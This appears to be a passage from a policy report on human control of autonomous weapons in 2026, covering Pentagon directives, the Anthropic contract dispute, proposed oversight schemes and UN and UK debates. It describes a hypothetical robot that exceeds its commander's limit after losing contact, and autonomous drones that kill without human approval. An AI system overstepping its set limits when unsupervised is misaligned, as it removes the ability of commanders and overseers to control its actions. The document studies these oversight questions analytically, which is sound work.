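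These warnings are sound but give a targeting officer little specific guidance. A staff could follow them by comparing each target with a recent image from outside the system, or merely by having someone look at the screen. The doctrine also suggests that AI can confirm information by quickly comparing data from several platforms, which helps only if the platforms don't all repeat the same outdated record, like the one for the school in Minab. The Joint Staff said the revision drew on several years of exercises, wargames and other lessons. The Iran war had begun at most about two months earlier, and it is unclear whether it influenced the text.

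### The June memorandum and the overdue update

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update the directive. It also replaced the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI and promised a classified annex.

The memorandum does not direct the Pentagon to keep or drop the words about human judgment. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon that attacks on its own could meet that definition if a person can switch it off. The memorandum also calls for systems that respect the chain of command, and it keeps commanders accountable for meeting their legal obligations. It would therefore be compatible with human approval of strikes, but it does not call for such approval.

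Reactions mostly concerned the safeguards that might be lost. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The privacy group EPIC was harsher, saying in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the order paid only lip service to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

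Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, raised a more military objection in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risk of friendly fire to American troops. He also argued that an accident could lead an ally to withdraw the use of its bases or airspace, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, one of his six questions was whether the Pentagon had assessed the possibility of such attempts. The Kuwaiti shootdown of three American jets in March shows how easily friendly fire can happen in a crowded sky, though nothing published so far ties it to an autonomous weapon.

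The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one. No public evidence shows a change to the standard of human judgment or to the senior review. An unpublished update is possible, given how the targeting doctrine changed in April. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members of Congress would know before the public did.

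Hegseth has meanwhile shortened other approvals. On 28 September he signed a memo on counter-drone weapons, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He asked lawyers to finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, stopped the services from repeating one another's safety reviews, and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. Faster review is easy to defend for weapons that fire only at drones, but ten days could be too short to review a system that might also fire at crewed aircraft.

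### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier may set stricter limits than the government's own. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The order implied that the department would also reassess its own earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance inside the United States.

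Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company also held that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better models could remove the first objection but not the second. Neither objection ruled out military work such as Claude's role in the Iran campaign.

The June memorandum gives the fullest account of the government's reasons, though it came months after the quarrel began and does not name the company. It says that troops must be able to count on their tools when they matter most, and that no company may be able to disable an AI system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also stresses the constitutional chain of command. On this view, elected leaders and the officers under them, not contractors, decide how to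 use force within the law.

The argument about reliability of supply is strong against a company that could switch off a model during a battle, but weaker against a limit written into a contract, because planners know about the limit and can buy another product for the excluded task. Still, they may not foresee every task, and replacing a model built into other software takes time. The argument about democratic authority is harder to answer. If every supplier imposed its own ethics, the limits on American weapons would depend on which companies won the contracts.

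Anthropic's position has a practical advantage, though. American law does not require a person to approve each attack, so "any lawful use" includes autonomous weapons. The main remaining restraint is Directive 3000.09, but the Pentagon can rewrite it or waive the review it requires. A contractual ban would still apply until the contract ended. A company also knows some of its model's faults better than a buyer does, although it knows less about the battlefield and is not accountable for the strike.

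In February and March the Pentagon took measures against Anthropic, including designating it a supply chain risk, a label associated with suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage or spying. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked parts of the government's action in late March, but in April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation while it considered a separate challenge. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reported that by late October Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear that challenge. Companies normally ask for this after losing before a three-judge panel, so the designation had probably survived to that point.

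The June memorandum extends the pressure to other suppliers. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring think this targets companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A single refusal might not count as a pattern, but few companies would want to test that. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year if national security requires it, and must report each one to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

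### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a command for autonomous and robotic weapons. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a four-star officer will lead it and that the target date is 1 October 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt, under Owen West and Max Strasiser, is doing the preparatory work. Hegseth said the pace of war was changing faster than the process that supports it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

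The command's approved mission is to produce large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems and adapt them quickly. This mission does not change who approves a strike, and many uncrewed systems have a pilot on the ground, but some will probably choose their own targets. The Army wants to speed up several projects, including "autonomous fires", and field them by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

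The new way of buying weapons could conflict with the senior review. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reported that West and Strasiser wrote in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. The directive lets units use an unapproved weapon in tests and exercises, but it treats any operational use, even of a prototype, as fielding. An autonomous weapon that is not exempt therefore needs approval or a waiver before anyone can measure its performance in combat.

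Frequent updates make this harder. Suppose that engineers substantially change a drone's targeting software every six weeks, and that the two reviews take ten weeks each. (These numbers are invented.) Then

new versions during the reviews = 20 weeks ÷ 6 weeks ≈ 3

and crews would always fly software that is about three versions old. Against an enemy who changes his decoys every month, that could lead to more mistakes as well as more misses. Reviewers could avoid the problem by approving a range of software changes in advance, within fixed limits on targets and places. They would then need someone to check that each update stayed within those limits, which is the kind of monitoring that three of the ten officials in the October audit could not vouch for.

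The command is still a plan. The president can establish it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special powers over budgets and purchasing that Hegseth wants may need legislation. A memo of 30 November set 7 January 2027 as the deadline for sending a nominee to the president. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that, according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the legislation.

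### What Congress has required

Congress does not appear to have passed any law by early December 2026 that requires a person to approve each strike. Besides the 30-day notice of changes to the directive, recent defence laws require an annual report, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the United States has approved and deployed, and notice to Congress of any waiver of the senior review. These disclosures could reveal, at least to the committees, whether the waiver has become routine, but they give Congress no power to block a weapon beyond its usual control of money and legislation.

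A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, but committee approval does not bind the Pentagon. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would authorize a robotic and autonomous systems command much like Hegseth's, with its own budget and authority over operational tests. The command would have both an interest in fielding these weapons quickly and a role in judging whether they work. The House had no matching provision, and by December support for including the command in the final bill looked tenuous, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported.

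The Pentagon can revise or waive the directive alone, but it could not do the same to a human-approval clause in law unless Congress gave it that power. The prospects for such a clause may change with the leadership of the armed services committees. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control on 3 January 2027, with Adam Smith in line to lead the House committee and Jack Reed the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

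## Proposals for where the human decision should sit

Pentagon policy leaves officials to settle, for each weapon, what a person must decide and when. Soldiers, engineers and lawyers have proposed more definite rules. Some want a person to approve every attack, while others would have people make the decision in the hours before launch or when the system is designed.

| Proposal | What a person decides | When | If communications fail |
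|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every attack | Whether to attack this target | Shortly before firing | The weapon may attack only what someone has already approved |
| Minimum delay | Whether to stop or accept a machine's recommendation | In the five seconds or more before firing | No rule |
| Program and map | Which types of target a weapon may attack, where and until when | Before launch | The weapon carries on within those limits |
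| Oversight set by risk | How much risk to accept, and whether to fire | Before the battle and before each attack | The target waits for approval |
| Command by intent | The purpose of a mission and its limits | Before the mission | The machine works out what the commander would want |
| Watching for system-wide faults | How to balance two kinds of error, and when to halt the system | At design and during operations | Nobody can see a fault or halt the system |
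| Software that challenges targets | Whether to attack, after reading the objections | Before firing | The target waits for approval |

### Approval of every attack

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, defends human approval with a story about his own mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

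Ramos thinks software might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports, but he would not let it make the decision. A child crouching beside a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he argues that soldiers judge such scenes by inferring intent and that software cannot do this. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler.

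His story shows that human approval doesn't guarantee accuracy, since he had good sensors and trained men and still chose wrongly. The duty to judge civilian harm is a better reason for a late human decision. An attacker must weigh the expected harm against the military gain, and both can change within minutes. Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross, quoted in Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*, points out that a combatant may surrender or be wounded, and that civilians may enter the area. The military gain can also disappear. A bridge may be worth destroying when enemy tanks are about to cross it, but not an hour later, when they are already on the other side.

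Even a lawful strike can be unwise. According to the essay in War on the Rocks, in British targeting a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether forces should carry it out.

People can also refuse to fire. In *AI weapons systems are already here*, Kenneth Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, recalls that Hosni Mubarak lost power in Egypt after his army made clear it would not fire on protesters. Roth argues that autonomous weapons would have fired. But a person may also choose to kill unlawfully, like the Russian drone operators who hunt civilians in southern Ukraine. Slugger O'Toole's *Why a treaty on ‘killer robots’ would not stop ‘human safaris’…* (2026) describes one such attack on a 52-year-old vegetable seller at a market in Kherson on 4 August 2026. The man held up a handful of garlic to show the operator what he was, but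 the drone still exploded and wounded him.

The rule hampers military operations most where jamming is worst, because a drone that loses its link before anyone has chosen a target would have to break off. The rule may still be justified in a crowded street, where the drone is most likely to mistake a civilian for a soldier.

### A minimum delay before firing

Under a rule that only requires approval, an officer can still approve a strike in one second. Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst, wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, she bases the figure largely on studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car. With less than about three seconds, drivers cannot form even a basic picture of what is happening. Their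 understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven seconds.

The rule would exclude defences against incoming munitions, such as systems that protect tanks from rockets. Commanders could waive the rule when operations required it, or demand a longer delay, for instance where many civilians live.

A five-second delay would make little difference against most other targets. A truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 42 metres in that time. A missile flying at 850 metres a second covers more than four kilometres, so the exclusion is necessary. The rule would also be easy to enforce, because an inspector could read the delay from the system's log, which is not possible for a requirement that an officer exercise "appropriate" judgment.

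But there is little evidence for the five-second figure. A driver looks up and sees the road, whereas a targeting officer may see only a label and a score. In Viteznik's own example, a naval officer reads that her system has classified a boat as hostile with 94 per cent confidence. She has no time to check whether the radio signal behind that score came from the boat in the picture, and five seconds would not be enough.

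Viteznik also cites the 2003 Tornado shootdown, saying the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds to decide. British investigators put the time at about a minute, and the crew still fired. Both that minute and the 20-second check in Gaza that an Israeli officer described would have met the proposed five-second minimum. The minimum could prevent reflex approvals, but an officer could comply with it just by waiting.

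The proposal also sets no rule for what happens if a drone loses its communications link. Unless Congress required someone to be watching, the drone could wait five seconds and attack on its own.

### Approval of a program and a map

In a post for the Lieber Institute, Michael Carey accepts that nobody will approve some attacks individually, and proposes that commanders instead approve a program and a map before launch. The program sets out which types of target a weapon may attack, the rules for attacking them and how much the weapon may do alone. The map divides the battlefield into areas, each with a limit on autonomy that expires at a set time. Testers would also rate each weapon, and only a highly rated one could act alone in a risky area.

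Suppose a crew launches a drone to hunt tanks, and jamming soon cuts its link to them. The drone is rated to choose targets on its own only in low-risk areas. Its route crosses a field, a village and the grounds of a hospital.

| Area | What the commander found | Limit until 14:40 | What the drone does without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty field | No civilians or friendly troops | It may attack any tank it recognizes | Attacks tanks until 14:40, then stops |
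| Village | Families still live there | A pilot must confirm each target | Flies over without attacking |
| Hospital and the 500 metres around it | Patients, staff and ambulances | No attacks | Flies over without attacking |

The ban around the hospital is stricter than Carey requires. He would let a weapon with a high enough rating choose targets there, and would allow one with a lower rating if a pilot controlled it.

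The drone changes its behaviour when it crosses a line on the stored map or when its clock reaches 14:40, so it needs no message from the crew. When its permission expires, it switches to its most restrictive mode. Armies already use similar tools when they open and close "kill boxes", areas where forces may fire under agreed conditions, and mark places where nobody may fire.

The drone must know where it is, however. If jamming also blocks satellite navigation, it has to estimate its position from its own movements, and the error grows. Suppose the field is 2 kilometres wide and the error grows by one metre a second. To be sure of staying inside, the drone must keep that far from both edges:

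usable width = 2,000 metres − 2 × (1 metre a second × seconds since the last reliable position)

After five minutes, 1,400 metres are left. After about 17 minutes, none are left, and the drone should stop attacking even though its permission has not expired. Carey proposes measuring this drift in advance and refusing to certify a drone for areas where the drift would be too large.

An outdated map is harder to guard against. If families flee the village at 14:10 and walk across the field, the drone will still treat the field as empty. Carey admits that keeping the classifications right as the battle moves is the real work. It could be a great deal of work. A front 20 kilometres long and 25 deep contains 500 one-kilometre squares. If officers recheck each square every two hours and spend five minutes on it, the headquarters needs

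500 squares × 5 minutes ÷ 120 minutes = 20.8,

or 21 officers at work at any moment. Squares two kilometres wide would need only six officers, but more of them would contain both a field and somebody's house. Carey would welcome maps drafted by AI, with people making the final classification. That would save time, but an officer who approves hundreds of machine-drawn squares may check them no better than he would check hundreds of machine-chosen targets.

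A test in Ukraine two years ago shows how important the choice of area is. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area, he said. Anyone in the field who was wounded, surrendering or lost was protected only if the software recognized this.

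Another limit is that a map can restrict where a drone attacks but cannot control where it lands when something goes wrong. In the Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, the drone missed the object that its software had picked at the petrol station and exploded nearby, according to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there's no going back*. It killed three people, including a 19-year-old student. An honest commander would have to leave a margin for such failures and would not class a city petrol station as low-risk.

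Carey's proposal is still the most convincing for drones that lose their links, because it lets a person make a real choice without hurry. Investigators could also ask who drew the area, what that person knew and when the permission expired. The proposal is weaker where pilots could keep control through a fibre-optic cable, because they would see any families in the field.

### Oversight that varies with risk

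Staff at a headquarters with thousands of proposed targets cannot check each one equally well. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, proposes letting a controller decide how many steps people must check. A person would always make the final decision to fire.

The controller uses two inputs, each scored from 0 to 100. The image-recognition software supplies its confidence that it has found a target. The commander sets a dial for how much risk he will accept, perhaps low in a city and high when the enemy is about to overrun his troops. The controller classes both inputs as low, moderate or high, which gives nine combinations and therefore nine rules. Under the paper's scheme, people check the most when both inputs are low and the least when both are high. The full set could look like this:

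| | Low risk tolerance | Moderate risk tolerance | High risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low AI confidence | Maximum oversight | Maximum | Moderate |
| Moderate AI confidence | Maximum | Moderate | Minimum |
| High AI confidence | Moderate | Minimum | Minimum |

With maximum oversight, a person checks the output of every step. With moderate oversight, a person steps in when the software's confidence or its estimate of the danger to civilians and friendly troops fails to meet a strict threshold. With minimum oversight, software does everything up to the final approval.

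The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a score can belong partly to two classes, so that a tiny change in the score does not cause a sudden jump. In the paper's example the commander's dial is at 33, which counts as half low and half moderate. The software's confidence is 66, which counts as half moderate and half high. Four rules therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If minimum oversight counts as 0, moderate as 0.5 and maximum as 1, the table above gives

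0.25 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.5.

The controller treats anything between 0.25 and 0.75 as moderate oversight.

If the commander turns the dial up to 66, the same image scores 0.125 and gets minimum oversight. The method is attractive because this flexibility frees analysts to study doubtful images while clear ones move on. But commanders are most likely to raise the dial when targets are piling up and staff are tired, and the officer who makes the final decision would then receive more targets that nobody had examined.

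Confidence scores also miss some errors. Lowrance and colleagues note that software trained on exposed vehicles in summer may fail on half-hidden ones in winter, and can still give high confidence scores when it does. No score based on an image would have shown that the naval building in Minab had become a school. Lowrance and colleagues suggest adding inputs such as the risk to civilians, which would help if the underlying data were current. They also call for experiments, because they had not yet tried the controller they designed with a working staff.

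### Command by intent

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending mission command to machines. Under mission command, officers explain what a mission is for and set limits, then leave their subordinates to work out how to do it. They think that constant supervision of machines wastes the benefits of autonomy and gives the enemy a communications link to attack.

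They illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The robot offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly hidden one. He tells it to put concealment before speed and to notify him, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. The robot slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 or 3 per cent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The robot tries to report this, but the message fails, and it goes ahead anyway. The commander approves the detour when he learns of it.

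A good corporal would probably have done the same, and a robot that waited by the tree might have let the soldier die. Responsibility also stays with the officer who gave the order, as it already does in armies.

But the robot exceeded its limit after losing contact, when nobody could stop it, whereas Carey's drone would become more restricted when it left its approved area. In an evacuation, waiting can kill the patient, but a weapon that waits usually just misses a target, so there is much less reason to let it exceed a limit. Suppose a commander orders a drone to stop a column of tanks but not to fire within a kilometre of a village, and the tanks enter the village after the link fails. A drone that prioritised stopping the tanks over its other orders would attack among the houses.

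Hepworth and colleagues also acknowledge that while a commander can develop confidence in a machine, the two cannot trust each other as soldiers do. They add that researchers lack a good way to measure whether a machine has understood an order. Until researchers have one, command by intent is easier to defend for carrying casualties and supplies than for choosing whom to kill.

### Watching for system-wide faults

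In an essay for the Modern War Institute, management professor Michael Santoro argues that the last moment before an attack is the worst time to rely on a person. He gives the example of soldiers who have a report linking a threat to a white van and then see one that may be carrying explosives or a family. He says that if the soldiers can judge the van by its movements and timing, engineers can build those clues into software, and that nobody should trust the soldiers' judgment with a life if they are relying on instinct under stress.

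Every rule for attacking vans must balance the risk of missing threats against the risk of killing innocent people. Santoro wants senior people to set that balance in advance, under the law and the rules of engagement, so that it does not vary with each soldier's fear or fatigue. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as an unusual pattern of attacks, and intervene if they saw any. Engineers, buyers and commanders would each answer for their own part, with heavier consequences for recklessness than for an honest mistake.

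Consistency is an advantage, and an operator who has only the software's information has little to add. But a soldier near the van may have information that the software lacks, such as a call from a neighbour who knows the driver. Santoro also argues that a person would do no better than software in a situation too unusual for the software to handle. This argument is incomplete, because a person who recognizes that the situation is unusual can hold fire and ask for help, though engineers could try to build that caution into the software too.

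Patterns also take time to appear. In a hypothetical case, a software update raises the share of wrong strikes from 2 to 10 per cent, and operators will halt the system once they have confirmed five mistakes. If they can assess every strike, this takes 50 strikes on average. If they can assess only a quarter of them, it takes 200, of which about 20 are wrong. Watching for faults can therefore limit the harm when a system errs repeatedly, as with a ship's gun that keeps firing at the wrong objects, but it does little for the first victims and would not prevent a single error like the strike on the school in Minab.

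### Software that challenges proposed targets

The War on the Rocks essay proposes keeping human approval but giving officers better reasons to refuse. An AI "red team" would look for legal, ethical and strategic arguments against each proposed target. It might find a similar strike that went badly or warn that an ally would object. Officers often lack the time to search for these problems themselves, and software can do it quickly.

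Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. The challenger flags 18 of them and also raises false alarms about 98 of the 980 sound ones. Officers then have 116 targets to study. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 39 hours of work, compared with 333 hours for the whole list. (These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones for such a system.)

Two wrong targets would get through without a flag, and officers might treat the lack of a flag as proof that those targets were sound, as some American staff reportedly did with Maven before the Minab strike. The challenger would also need sources outside the target database, or it would repeat the database's mistakes.

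War on the Rocks treats automation bias and opaque reasoning as problems for designers to solve rather than reasons to keep AI out of oversight. That is reasonable for planned strikes, where an officer has time to follow up an objection. The approach is less useful to a drone pilot who has 40 seconds to decide, and no use once the pilot's link to the drone has failed.

### The Red Cross proposal

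Armies could later abandon any of these arrangements. The Red Cross wants states to make some limits binding. In August 2026, its president and the UN Secretary-General jointly warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people autonomously, Savage Minds reports. They called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and on those that target people.

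Since 2021, the Red Cross has proposed that states restrict the autonomous weapons they do not ban. The limits would cover the types of target, the area, the duration and the situations in which forces may use a weapon. A person would also have to supervise it and be able to switch it off. Phalanx could meet these terms on a warship at sea. A drone that hunts tanks might meet them in an empty area, but only while it had a link to its supervisor. The proposal would make a drone that searches for soldiers on foot illegal everywhere.

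The Red Cross's limits resemble Carey's map, but his proposal would allow drones to keep attacking without a human supervisor, so the two conflict where jamming is heaviest. The Red Cross has the better argument where civilians might walk into the area. Armies will find its terms hardest to accept on a front where small groups of infantry are among the main targets and few communication links still work.

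A ban on targeting people would protect soldiers in the field near Bakhmut more than any rule about maps, because such an attack would be unlawful however the field was classified. But the ban would not cover the Kherson operator, who chose his victim himself, or Lavender, which suggested people for officers to approve. Roth complains that the UN talks concentrate on fully autonomous weapons and neglect AI that picks targets for ordinary weapons.

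### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so a single government can block one. Russia has done so repeatedly, according to Slugger O'Toole. The experts in these talks once used "meaningful human control" but now use "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which more governments can accept because it commits them to less.

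The UN General Assembly needs only a majority, and most of its members want rules. It passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to three. In October 2026, 163 states in one of its committees backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Supporters of negotiations include military powers such as France and Germany, which have joined 40 other states in saying that the draft rules are ready to negotiate, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British campaign group Article 36.

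The United States and Russia are the main opponents of strong wording. In early September 2026, 128 governments met to approve the experts' report. Roth says American and Russian lawyers weakened its wording on human checks of AI-selected targets and limited it to war, excluding a government's use of such weapons against its own people. Washington's resistance fits its view that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. That view is hard to reconcile with a treaty that sets a single level.

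At the convention's review conference in Geneva that November, states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, and the experts will recommend whether it should be binding. The Secretary-General had wanted states to finish a binding treaty by the end of the year. Neither the United States nor Russia blocked the agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reports. The Red Cross regretted that states had missed the chance to start negotiating one immediately.

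Nakamitsu has a point, because the talks now have a deadline and a task. But the two governments that weakened the September text can also weaken the instrument, or refuse to let it be binding. The states that want a treaty could negotiate one without them, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That treaty could be much stricter, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons. Some of those armies might still change their behaviour to keep the cooperation of allies that had joined.

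### Britain's debate in 2026

Britain long held that existing law was enough. But it joined the consensus in Geneva, and defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that people must be involved when forces use weapons that detect, select and engage targets, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. Earlier that year, his ministry had seemed to be moving away from requiring human involvement.

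Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, Article 36 welcomed the policy at the time for recognizing a line machines should not cross, but complained that it lacked detail. In February 2026 the ministry began to review its rules on autonomous systems because it thought them out of date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*.

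In late May, Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required", because Britain's enemies would not accept the same restrictions. Semafor reported that defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, and that other NATO countries were having similar debates. Carns also said that there "must be a human in the loop", which Carey calls a contradiction.

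Carns said his position fitted official policy, according to the Greek news site in.gr. He may have been right. In a 2024 statement to the UN, the UK government said it had no fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that work without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. "Context-appropriate" has never clearly meant that a person must choose each target. If ministers decide that launching a drone into a chosen area is appropriate involvement, the drone is not fully autonomous by this definition, and Britain could stop requiring people to choose targets without changing its stated policy.

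Carns had a reasonable military argument. British forces facing Russia would meet the same jamming as Ukraine, and a rule that grounded their drones could get soldiers killed. But "when required" leaves open who decides, for which targets and for how long, and a commander under attack will often feel that the exception is required. Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar, warned that such a change could put significant pressure on the law that governs accountability, predictability and the protection of civilians. TecnoAndroid mentions a Ukrainian drone that hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake in May 2026, possibly because Russian jamming had confused an autonomous system. An exception limited to a mapped area and a set period, as Carey proposes, would be easier to defend than one that depends on the word "required".

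*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a new government under Andy Burnham has since increased its commitment to military AI. Much of the British effort goes into software that helps people choose targets. In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that will develop such tools for Asgard, a programme backed by more than £1 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Critics told the magazine that faster targeting would inevitably kill more civilians. Quicker software could instead leave more time for checks, but the ministry's stated aim is to find and strike targets rapidly.

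The ministry is also building a Digital Targeting Web to connect weapons and speed up decisions, with the first parts due in 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. Under the 2022 policy, an officer's approval of each target these systems proposed would count as human involvement. The policy sets no minimum for how long the officer must spend on each target or what evidence the officer must see.
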